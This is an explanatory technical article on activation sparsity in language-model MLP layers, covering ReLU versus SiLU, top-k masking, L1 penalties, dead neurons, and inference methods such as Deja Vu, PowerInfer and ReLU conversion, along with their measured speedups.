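# Top-k activation sparsity in language model MLPs: faster inference, its costs, and its effect on interpretability

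## How MLP layers work and what skipping neurons saves

Activation sparsity is the share of a neural network's hidden units that output exactly zero on a given input. In large language models, the term mostly refers to the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward networks (FFNs), which hold most of the weights. A unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the layer's result, so a program that knows where the zeros are can skip part of the calculation. Researchers have found such zeros in existing models, created them in others by keeping only the k largest activations for each token (top-k masking), and trained new models to produce more of them. Most of this work aims to make inference (running a trained model) more efficient. Sparsity also interests interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, because a layer with few active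 units per token may be easier to understand.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, often of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Every block contains an attention layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector separately.

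### The output as a sum over neurons

The plain MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. For an input vector x of d numbers and a layer of n neurons, leaving out constant terms,

y = V f(Kx)

Multiplying x by K gives one number per neuron. The activation function f acts on each of those numbers, and V turns the n results back into a vector of d numbers. The hidden layer is wide: Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, give n = 4d as the typical size. A neuron is one of the n hidden units together with its weights, which are a row kᵢ of K and a column vᵢ of V. Writing hᵢ = f(kᵢ · x) for its activation, the same output is

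y = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to its output.

If hᵢ is zero, the term hᵢvᵢ is also zero, so the hardware can skip vᵢ. This saves both the multiplications and fetching those weights from memory. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* that avoiding the memory fetches is often the larger saving. If a fraction s of the activations are zero, the work on V falls in the ideal case to 1 − s of what it was.

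Most recent models use a gated MLP instead, which has three matrices: a gate matrix G, an "up" matrix U and a "down" matrix V.

y = V (f(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The sign ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Neuron i now has three sets of weights, and its activation is a product, hᵢ = f(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x). The output is still the sum of the hᵢvᵢ. If the gate f(gᵢ · x) is zero, hᵢ is zero whatever the value of uᵢ · x, so the hardware can skip uᵢ as well as vᵢ.

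### ReLU, top-k masking and thresholding on the same numbers

Whether any exact zeros appear depends first on f. ReLU, the older choice, is max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. SiLU, common in gated MLPs, is x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1. It shrinks negative inputs towards zero but almost never outputs exactly zero, so replacing ReLU with SiLU loses the zeros. In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) attribute the move away from ReLU to smoother training and better results in practice.

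The table applies each operation to the same made-up vector of eight values. In a real layer, top-k masking and thresholding usually come after an activation function such as SiLU, but the table applies them to the raw numbers so that the rows can be compared.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 8 |
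| SiLU | 2.20 | −0.09 | 0.64 | −0.27 | 0.05 | 0.39 | −0.16 | 1.02 | 8 |
| ReLU | 2.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 5 |

ReLU and the threshold each keep five values, but the sets differ. ReLU selects by sign, so it keeps 0.1 and discards −1.6, the second-largest value by magnitude. This does no harm in a model trained with ReLU, because the rest of the network never received negative activations, but it can change the output substantially in a model trained with SiLU. Thresholding removes the values with the smallest magnitudes, which contribute least to the sum if the output vectors vᵢ are of similar length. Top-k masking can rank by value, as in the table, or by magnitude, in which case −1.6 would displace 0.9.

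If all eight inputs are halved, ReLU still leaves five values and top-k masking still leaves three, but the threshold of 0.5 leaves three instead of five. The amount of work can therefore vary from token to token with a threshold, while top-k masking fixes it in advance. A drawback of top-k masking is that the hardware has to compare all the activations in a layer before it can discard any. Richter and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer thresholds on chips that spread one layer over many cores. Their version of the threshold also moves the surviving values towards zero by the size of the threshold, so 2.4 would become 1.9 and −1.6 would become −1.1.

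If k is too small, much of the layer's output is lost. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations per token in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the explained variance was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.24. Each small activation contributes little, but together they can make up most of the output.

### The L1 penalty and dead neurons

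Developers who control the training can ask for zeros directly. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. The L1 penalty adds a charge on the sum of the absolute activations:

loss = prediction loss + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

Developers average or sum the penalty over layers and tokens. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) averages it over layers, tokens and neurons, and uses it with ReLU.

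The L1 penalty uses absolute values, so it pushes equally hard on small and large activations. On the ReLU row of the table, the sum is 5.3, and lowering the 0.1 to zero reduces it by as much as lowering the 2.4 to 2.3. Under a penalty on squares, the first change would reduce the penalty by 0.01 and the second by 0.47, so training would shrink the large activations and leave the small ones roughly where they were. The L1 penalty instead drives a small activation all the way to zero, unless the neuron improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A higher λ gives more zeros and worse predictions. The penalty also needs an activation function that can output zero. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) applied it without replacing SiLU and got little sparsity and a worse model.

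*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead neuron as one that becomes inactive during training and from then on outputs zero on the entire training set. With ReLU, this tends to be permanent because the function is flat for negative inputs, so the neuron's incoming weights receive no gradient (the signal training uses to adjust them). Strong pressure towards sparsity is likely to make dead neurons more common.

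Dead neurons inflate sparsity figures. If a layer is at 90% sparsity and 70% of its neurons are dead, the remaining 30% are each active on a third of tokens on average, which is not especially selective. Dead neurons can also be deleted once, so skipping them requires no special code. The proportion of dead neurons varies a lot between models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found that more than 70% of neurons were dead in some of the early layers of the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of ReLU models that Meta released in 2022. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that about 30% of all hidden units fell out of use early in training and that the remaining 90% of training could be run with those units removed. *Aurora* (2026) reports many dead neurons in the early layers of the released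 model Rnj-1 but consistently under 0.1% beyond layer ten. It also reports that nearly all of the dead neurons were dead on code, mathematics and ordinary prose alike.

### Prefill, decode and the cost of reading weights

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. Both stages do about the same arithmetic per token, but decode for a single user needs more memory traffic per token. The chip must move the weights from main memory to its arithmetic units before it can multiply by them, and prefill does this once for the whole prompt, while single-user decode repeats it for every token.

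*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how long OPT-175B takes to process a prompt and to generate text on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Processing a 128-token prompt takes 17.9 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20.6 milliseconds of memory reads, in which the GPUs read the weights, about 330 gigabytes, once. Generating 128 tokens takes the same amount of arithmetic, but the GPUs read the weights 128 times, about 41 terabytes in total, which takes 2,600 milliseconds. Arithmetic and reading overlap, so the slower of the two determines the total time. During generation, or decode, reading is slower and takes about 145 times as long as the arithmetic.

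The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, generalizes this. A chip's speed on a task is at most the smaller of two numbers: its peak rate of arithmetic, and its memory bandwidth times the number of operations the task performs per byte read. The figures from *Deja Vu* imply that the eight GPUs can do roughly 156 operations in the time they need to read one byte. Single-user decode performs about one operation per byte, since each two-byte weight takes a multiplication and an addition, so more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity is idle. The 128-token prompt performs about 135 operations per byte, which is close to balance, and with a longer prompt arithmetic would become the limit.

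These are calculations from hardware specifications, but measurements are consistent with them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, ran a chat workload on A100s and recorded high use of the arithmetic units in prefill and high use of memory bandwidth in decode. Activation sparsity therefore helps most in decode, where the chip does not read the weights of skipped neurons. This holds for one user at a time. When a server decodes many requests together, it reads each weight once for all of them, so much of the advantage is lost.

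### The ceiling for a gated MLP

A zero is useful only if the program learns of it before it reads the weights concerned, and for a gated MLP this puts a limit on the gain. Lomeli and colleagues derive it as follows. Each of the three matrices has nd weights, so the full layer takes 3nd multiply-adds per token. The zeros come to light only after the layer has computed f(Gx), so the work on G always costs the full nd. After that, at sparsity s, the layer needs only a share 1 − s of U and the same share of V. The total is

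nd + 2(1 − s)nd = (3 − 2s)nd

and the saving, as a ratio of the full cost to the reduced cost, is 3/(3 − 2s). At 90% sparsity this is 3/1.2 = 2.5. Even if every activation were zero it would only be 3, since the gate remains. With d = 2,560 and n = 7,168, a size that Lomeli and colleagues use as an illustration, the full layer takes 55 million multiply-adds per token and the layer at 90% sparsity takes 22 million, of which the gate accounts for 18 million. For a single token the ratio holds for memory reads as well, because the hardware uses each weight once.

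The saving depends on where the zeros arise. If a rule acts on the finished product hᵢ rather than on the gate, as the top-k masking of Ye and colleagues does in gated models, the layer must compute both Gx and Ux in full and can save only on V. The ratio is then 3/(3 − s), which is 1.43 at 90% sparsity and never more than 1.5. For an MLP without a gate, the ratio is 2/(2 − s), which is 1.82 at 90% sparsity and never more than 2. Designs that predict which neurons will be active, or that reduce the gate's computation, can exceed these limits.

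Actual speedups are smaller than the theoretical ones because the active neurons are scattered through the weight matrices, and GPUs read memory fastest in long contiguous blocks. At 90% sparsity, Lomeli and colleagues measured a 2.06x speedup on a GPU for the MLP alone, compared with a theoretical 2.5x.

The rest of the model gains nothing at all. Suppose the MLP layers take two thirds of the time and everything else one third. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is

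1/3 + (2/3)(3 − 2s)/3 = 1 − 4s/9

which comes to 0.6 at 90% sparsity, a speedup of 1.67 for the whole model.

| Sparsity | MLP speedup | Whole-model speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 1.73 |
| 99% | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.80 |

Most of the speedup is reached by 90% sparsity, and going from 90% to 99% adds only about 7%. Lomeli and colleagues measured a 1.53x speedup on a CPU for a complete 5.8-billion-parameter model at 90% sparsity, somewhat below the 1.67x in the table.

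Two thirds is a convenient estimate of the MLP's share of decode time, though it is often too high. It matches the MLP's share of the weight reads in OPT-175B, but when Liu and colleagues timed that model generating one token after a short prompt, the MLP layers took 19 of 40 milliseconds, attention took 13, and most of the remainder was communication between the GPUs. At that share, a 2.5-fold gain in the MLP would make the whole model only 1.4 times as fast. The MLP's share also falls as the text gets longer, because the MLP does the same amount of computation for each token while attention has to go back over all the earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues found that, at contexts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the MLP took more of the decode time than attention in a 32-billion-parameter model but less in an 8-billion-parameter one. They cite earlier studies as showing that attention dominates in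 both beyond about 16,000 tokens. Skipping neurons helps most in a large model with a short context and one user.

### Why neurons are hard to interpret, and what sparsity might change

Most neurons in language models appear to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Monosemantic neurons, which respond to one recognisable thing, would be easier to interpret. However, Ye and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons score about as well on standard interpretability tests as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to untangle a model's activations. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents as a direction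 in the space of its activations. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some neurons must then serve several features. Features stored this way interfere with each other, but the interference is small if the features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron handled a single feature when each feature was present 30% of the time, but all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature was present 0.1% of the time.

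Sparse neuron activation might discourage superposition, even though the rarity of features in the data encourages it. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that it works partly by eliminating the less important features. They also argue that an ordinary layer favors neurons that each represent several features, because a neuron takes the same computation whether or not it is active. If only active neurons required computation, a developer could replace one neuron that represents five rare features with five neurons that represent one each, and total computation would hardly change because the five would seldom be active together. Elhage and colleagues call the premise too optimistic, and the gated MLP supports their doubt, since it computes the gate for every neuron. Extra neurons also take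 up memory. Most methods for faster inference make fewer neurons active without adding any, which leaves no spare neurons to represent the features separately. Even a few active neurons can also represent features in combination. In one of the toy networks, two neurons represented three features, one of which showed up only as both neurons being active at once.

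## OPT and Deja Vu: models that are sparse without being asked

A model trained with ReLU can end up with very few active neurons even without an L1 penalty or a top-k rule. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured this in a range of transformers. The main ones were T5, which reads a text with one stack of blocks (the encoder) and writes its output with another (the decoder), and ViT, which classifies images. Both used ReLU, although ViT normally uses GELU, which, like SiLU, is smooth and gives almost no exact zeros. The switch to ReLU lowered ViT's accuracy on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) from 47.78% to 47.58%.

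At the start of training, about half of the activations in T5-Base were zero, as expected from random weights. By the end, 97.3% were zero on average across the layers, so a typical token activated about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer. The share of active neurons ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. ViT was somewhat denser, with 6.3% active. The figures for T5 hardly changed on text the model had not trained on.

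Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the layer they examined most closely, the first encoder layer of a released T5-Base, so dead neurons don't explain the sparsity there. Over about 410,000 tokens, 93.5% of the layer's neurons were active less than 10% of the time, and a few were active about half the time. They report that the other layers looked similar. T5 therefore differs from OPT-66B, where most neurons in some early layers are dead.

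Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, many middle layers of the 32-layer version had less than 1% of neurons active, and no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse. When they varied only the width, wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number. A wider model therefore still does more computation per token, though less than its size would suggest.

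Li and colleagues also trained T5 and ViT with top-k masking after ReLU from the start, which makes the savings available during training too. Keeping 64 activations per token in T5, or 256 in ViT, nearly matched the ordinary models. For a T5 with 3 billion parameters and k = 128, accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Ye and colleagues had a much worse result, losing most of a layer's output when they kept ten activations, but they applied the mask only after training.

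Top-k masking had benefits in ViT besides efficiency. With k = 128, accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet was almost the same as the ordinary model's (74.83% against 74.85%). When Li and colleagues replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the masked model reached 30.80% and the ordinary one 25.35%. The masked model also performed better on noisy test images, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Li and colleagues regard the mask as regularization, a constraint that stops a network from memorizing errors in its training data. All these tests used images, so they are weak evidence about language models.

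An 11-billion-parameter T5 generating text for a single request on one Google TPUv4 chip took only about 10% less time per token with k at 128 or below. The program skipped the columns of V that the zeros would have multiplied, but it still computed all of Kx.

### Why training with ReLU produces zeros

Li and colleagues trained ViT on meaningless data to test whether sparsity reflects structure in the data, with different neurons learning to respond to different things. In every layer, fewer than 10% of neurons were active, both with random labels and with images made of random pixels. With an endless supply of random images and labels, so that the network could not memorize anything, the share of active neurons in the middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%. Data therefore affects the level of sparsity, but even with nothing to learn, the networks ended up with far fewer active neurons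 than the 50% they started with.

Li and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in the first steps of training. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, extended their argument to deeper networks. The simplest case is a single layer with random weights. Let p = Kx be the numbers that enter ReLU, let t be the correct output, and let the loss be half the squared error. For an active neuron i, the loss changes with pᵢ at the rate

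∂loss/∂pᵢ = vᵢ · (h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ − t)

Before training, the vectors vᵢ are random. They average to zero and have no relation to each other or to t. On average, therefore, vᵢ · t is zero, and so is vᵢ · vⱼ for any other neuron j. Only the neuron's product with itself remains:

average of ∂loss/∂pᵢ = hᵢ × average of ‖vᵢ‖²

This is positive whenever the neuron is active, so raising pᵢ increases the loss and gradient descent lowers pᵢ. An untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output, which on average increases the error, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to lower the neuron's activation. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

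Gradient descent lowers pᵢ by changing the neuron's incoming weights, each in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the inputs come from an earlier ReLU, none of them is negative, so on average every weight moves down. Lower weights push more of the next layer's ReLU inputs below zero. Shvetsov and colleagues call this negative weight drift. In their experiments it appeared even when both inputs and targets were random numbers. As expected, it did not appear in a network's first layer, whose inputs had not passed through an activation function.

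The theory explains the direction of the change better than its size. It applies at initialization, when the vectors are still random and training has not yet adjusted V to the targets. Shvetsov and colleagues found that the drift mostly happened in the first iterations and then levelled off. In most of their networks, between 60% and 80% of the values entering the activation function were negative. GPT-nano, a very small language model, reached nearly 90% sparsity with ReLU, compared with 97% in T5. Normalization that recentres values around zero can interrupt the drift, as it did in an image network with batch normalization.

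Shvetsov and colleagues also forced different levels of sparsity on four kinds of small network, including GPT-nano. Performance was nearly flat up to about 70% sparsity and then fell steeply. They fitted the curve

relative performance = 0.978 − 0.635 s^16.72

where s is the sparsity and 1 is the best result for that network. The formula gives 0.976 at 70% sparsity, 0.87 at 90% and 0.71 at 95%. T5 did well at 97%, so 70% is not a general limit. The difference may be one of size: Li and colleagues found that wider layers need a smaller percentage of their neurons, and 5% of a narrow layer may simply be too few.

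### The effect of training data and model size

*Sparsing Law* (2024) examined how sparsity changes as models train on more data. It measured sparsity as the share of neurons a model can skip with at most a 1% rise in perplexity, which also works for activation functions that give no exact zeros. Sparsity followed a convergent power law, approaching a limit as training data grew, with the remaining distance shrinking as a power of the amount of data. Extra data can therefore change sparsity noticeably early in training but makes little difference later. ReLU models were also sparser than SiLU models.

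*Sparsing Law* found that model size had little effect on sparsity, whereas Li and colleagues found that larger models are sparser. The results may differ partly because of method, since Li and colleagues counted exact zeros and changed depth or width one at a time. *Sparsing Law* agrees with them on depth, because it found that models that are narrow for their depth tended to be sparser. On present evidence, developers cannot assume that making a model bigger will make it sparser.

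*Sparsing Law* trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters that reached 93.52% sparsity and ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version. At that sparsity, a gated MLP that computes its full gate could be at most 2.7 times as fast, so a 4.1-fold speedup also requires skipping some of the gate computation.

### How Deja Vu predicts which neurons will be active

Deja Vu (Liu et al., 2023) avoids that work by predicting which neurons will be active. It mainly targets OPT-175B, whose MLPs have no gate.

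Liu and colleagues first checked how much of the model a given input requires by running each input through the model twice. On the first run they recorded which MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) produced large outputs, and on the second they used only those. The two runs gave similar predictions even when the second left out 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads. The selection has to depend on context. When they chose neurons from the token's initial vector alone, before any attention layer had mixed in information from other tokens, accuracy dropped even at 50% sparsity.

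This test saves no time, since the first run computes everything. To save time, the program has to find the rows of K whose product with x is large without multiplying x by every row. Li and colleagues had suggested search algorithms for this in 2022, but the standard ones were too slow. Liu and colleagues considered two that took more than 4 and more than 10 milliseconds, while the MLP layer itself took 0.2 milliseconds.

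Deja Vu instead trained a small two-layer neural network, the predictor, for each MLP layer. The training data came from running the full model on 500 samples of web text and recording each layer's input and which neurons exceeded a threshold. Each predictor learned to identify those neurons from the input. On data held back from training, the predictors were more than 99% accurate in early layers and about 93% accurate in the last ones. During decode, the predictor lists the neurons it expects to exceed the threshold, and the GPU reads only the matching rows of K and columns of V. This reduces reads from both matrices, so the twofold limit for a plain MLP no longer applies.

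The predictor also takes time, and the MLP cannot start until the predictor finishes. Deja Vu hides this delay by giving each MLP's predictor the vector that enters the preceding attention layer, so the GPU can run the predictor and the attention layer at the same time. This works because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, and the output is usually much smaller than the input, so the vector changes little from one layer to the next. In OPT-175B, the vectors at consecutive layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 from the second layer on, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A second set of predictors chooses the attention heads in the same way, each using the input to the preceding MLP.

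A predictor becomes less accurate if it runs too far ahead of the MLP. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) tested different inputs for the MLP predictor on Meta's LLaMA models. Using the input to the same block's attention layer barely changed the share of active neurons that the predictor caught, but using the input to the previous block's MLP lowered that share markedly.

### Why the predictor selects too many neurons

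Deja Vu selects more neurons than the model needs. When Liu and colleagues tested the MLP predictor by itself, they set the sparsity to 85%, so it selected 15% of the neurons, about three times the 5% that had been enough in the two-run test. The extra neurons are included because missing an active neuron does much more harm than selecting an inactive one. When the predictor selects an inactive neuron, the GPU reads weights it doesn't need, but ReLU still gives zero and the output is unchanged. If it misses an active neuron, the output loses that neuron's contribution, and the error carries over into later layers.

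*LLM in a flash* (2023), which describes how to run models too large for a device's main memory, found a similar ratio. Its predictors selected about three times as many neurons as were active in an OPT model and about twice as many in Microsoft's Phi-2, and they missed very few active neurons. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure for Deja Vu of about 80% inactive neurons in OPT-30B. This would mean selecting 20% of the neurons, although by *PowerInfer*'s own count 97% of that model's activations are zero.

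The extra neurons reduce the savings less than you might expect from the ratio. Selecting 15% of the neurons avoids 85% of the reads from the MLP's weights, and a perfect predictor would avoid only another 10%. The predictors' weights can be comparable in size to the selected MLP weights. Song and colleagues put the predictors for OPT-175B at about 27 gigabytes, while 15% of the model's MLP weights is about 35 gigabytes. Looking ahead hides the wait for the predictor, but the GPU still has to read the predictor's weights.

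### What Deja Vu gained on OPT-175B

Liu and colleagues measured speed on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, generating text for one request at a time (a batch size of 1), with sparsity of about 75% across attention and MLP layers together. Deja Vu was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimized inference library, for prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. It was 4.8 to 6 times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face implementation, but part of that gap came from the slowness of the Hugging Face code.

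The speedup at 75% sparsity is only a factor of two, partly because communication between GPUs and other overheads, which sparsity cannot reduce, take 8 of the model's 40 milliseconds per token. Cutting the other 32 milliseconds to a quarter would bring the total to 16, a speedup of 2.5. The predictors and the less regular memory access reduce the speedup further.

Even that speedup required special GPU code. A standard implementation first copies the selected rows into a new block of memory and then multiplies, which triples the memory traffic. Deja Vu does both in one step. It also stores V so that each neuron's weights are adjacent in memory.

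Quality fell only slightly on the tests that Liu and colleagues ran. Average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks did not fall until total sparsity passed 75%. When only the MLP layers were sparse, at 85%, perplexity on one collection of web text rose from 7.72 to 7.74, and accuracy on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 72.6% to 72.1%. None of these tasks required long answers, in which small errors could build up. The speedup also depends on a small batch, because different requests activate different neurons.

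### PowerInfer: frequent neurons on the GPU, rare ones on the CPU

Deja Vu assumes that the whole model fits in GPU memory, since any neuron might be active for the next token. PowerInfer, from December 2023, was designed for home computers, whose GPUs rarely have enough memory for this. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, has 24 gigabytes and can hold only 37% of OPT-30B. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, splits the layers between the GPU and the CPU. When Song and colleagues ran OPT-30B this way, the CPU accounted for 98% of the computing time.

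PowerInfer divides the model by neuron instead of by layer. Song and colleagues recorded activations over about a million tokens of Wikipedia and found that 17% of the neurons in OPT-30B produced 80% of all activations. They call these neurons hot and the others cold. The most active 20% of neurons also overlapped by more than 90% between tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning.

Before the model runs, PowerInfer chooses which neurons to store on the GPU, aiming for the highest total activation frequency that fits in the available memory. A layer gets either no neurons on the GPU or enough to make up for the time the GPU and CPU spend exchanging results. While the model runs, predictors like those in Deja Vu pick the neurons for each token. The GPU computes the selected neurons it holds, the CPU computes the others, and the GPU adds up the results. The weights of the cold neurons stay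 in CPU memory. Song and colleagues found that, for batches of fewer than 32, the CPU could finish the calculation in less time than it would take to send the weights to the GPU and compute there.

On a PC with one RTX 4090, PowerInfer ran models with full 16-bit weights up to 11.69 times as fast as llama.cpp, averaging 8.32 tokens per second. With compressed weights, it was up to 8.00 times as fast and averaged 13.20 tokens per second. OPT-30B ran at 82% of its speed on an A100, which cost about ten times as much. These speedups are much larger than Deja Vu's, mainly because llama.cpp was such a slow baseline. Much of PowerInfer's gain comes from taking work away from the CPU, while Deja Vu's baseline already ran entirely on fast GPUs.

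The predictors take up GPU memory that the model could use, so PowerInfer gives smaller ones to the layers that are easier to predict and keeps the predictors to about 6% of the model's parameters. Shrinking them too far can make the model less accurate. In one test, cutting the predictors from 480 to 320 megabytes reduced their accuracy from 92% to 84% and the model's Winogrande score from 72.8% to 68.0%.

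At high sparsity, predicting which neurons will be active can take more arithmetic than computing them. *SparseInfer* (2024) examined PowerInfer on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model converted to ReLU, where the predictor takes about 19 million multiply-adds per layer and token and the full gated MLP takes 212 million. The predictor therefore takes more arithmetic than the active neurons once fewer than about 9% of neurons are active. Instead of a trained predictor, SparseInfer compares only the signs of the inputs and the gate weights, which made prediction 3.66 times as fast and cut its memory use from 1,480 to 337.5 megabytes.

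### The move to SiLU and GELU

By the time Deja Vu and PowerInfer appeared, many developers had stopped using ReLU. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models have gated MLPs with SiLU, and *ProSparse* (2024) describes most language models of the time as using functions such as GELU or Swish, another name for SiLU. Nvidia's Nemotron models were among the exceptions.

Developers moved away from ReLU to improve quality, but the activation function alone may account for little of the improvement. In ViT, the difference between GELU and ReLU was 0.2 percentage points. In GPT-nano, Shvetsov and colleagues got a lower loss with squared ReLU, which keeps ReLU's exact zeros, than with ReLU or GELU.

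The weight drift also occurs with SiLU and GELU, but it produces small numbers instead of zeros. In a gated MLP, even a small gate value can matter, because the layer multiplies it by a second number that may be large. Skipping such a neuron changes the output, so Song and colleagues measured the share of neurons they could skip for each token while changing perplexity by less than 1%.

| Model | MLP | Sparsity | What the figure counts |
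|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | Plain, ReLU | 97% | Exact zeros |
| Llama-2-13B, ReLU version | Gated, ReLU | 78% | Exact zeros |
| Llama-2-13B | Gated, SiLU | 43% | Skippable neurons |
| Yi-34B | Gated, SiLU | 53% | Skippable neurons |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Gated, SiLU | 40% | Skippable neurons |

The two versions of Llama-2-13B suggest that the activation function accounts for much of the difference. Activity was also less concentrated with SiLU. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 80% of the activations came from 75% of the neurons, compared with 17% of the neurons in OPT-30B, so there is less to gain from keeping the hot neurons on the GPU. Deja Vu set the MLP sparsity of BLOOM, an open model that uses GELU, at only 30%, compared with 85% for OPT-175B, and attributed the difference to the activation function.

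Later models may tolerate even less sparsity. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Yin and colleagues found almost no neurons with zero output in Llama-3, Phi and Gemma. They also tested models on questions about everyday physics with the neurons that had the smallest outputs switched off. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% of its accuracy with more than 60% of its neurons off, while Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot of accuracy with fewer than 20% off.

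## Converting trained models to ReLU: from "ReLU Strikes Back" to Meta's model casting

A developer can convert a trained model to ReLU, as was done with Llama-2-13B, by replacing its activation function and continuing training until the quality recovers. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) called this relufication.

The Apple team first tested whether ReLU makes a model worse. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT from scratch on 100 billion tokens with each of four activation functions of the form x · σ(βx): SiLU (β = 1), GELU (close to β = 1.7), a version with β = 8, and ReLU, which the function approaches as β grows. All four models reached similar accuracy, and sparsity rose with β. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that SiLU or GELU sometimes came out slightly ahead, and that ReLU would then need somewhat longer training to catch up.

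### Apple's two stages

Stage 1 of relufication replaces the GELU or SiLU in each MLP with ReLU and trains the model further on 30 billion tokens of web text, after which many neurons output exact zeros. Stage 2, which used 50 billion tokens, adds another ReLU after each normalization layer (the step that rescales a token's vector before it enters an attention or MLP layer). This puts zeros in the input vector x, so the hardware can also skip the weight matrix columns that those zeros would multiply. The matrices multiplied by x in the attention and MLP layers account for about 55% of the model's computation, compared with about 30% for the down matrix V.

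The table shows results for the largest OPT model converted and for two 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon and the first Llama. Accuracy is the average over nine tasks. OPT already uses ReLU, so it needed only stage 2.

| Model | Stage | Inactive neurons | Zeros in MLP input | Billion operations per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Original | 97% | 0% | 4.5 | 59.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 2 | 97% | 40% | 2.8 | 58.6% |
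| Falcon-7B | Original | 1% | 0% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 1 | 94% | 0% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 2 | 95% | 56% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama-7B | Original | 0% | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 62% | 0% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama-7B | 2 | 65% | 67% | 2.9 | 66.4% |

Falcon used a third of its original operations and lost 2 percentage points on average. It fell from 74.5% to 67.6% on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, but lost only half a point on questions about everyday physics.

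Some of the loss may come from the extra training rather than from ReLU, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, because the original models in the table did not receive that training. A fairer comparison is their test on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, for which they trained Llama further with each of SiLU, GELU and ReLU. Llama scored about 35% with all three. Falcon scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence either way.

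The converted OPT-6.7B is a better choice than a smaller model that uses as much computation. Judging by the accuracy of the original OPT models, an ordinary one with the same 2.8 billion operations would score more than 2 points lower. However, these figures all count operations and don't measure speed. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that operation counts track speed well in sparse models, but they did not time the converted ones.
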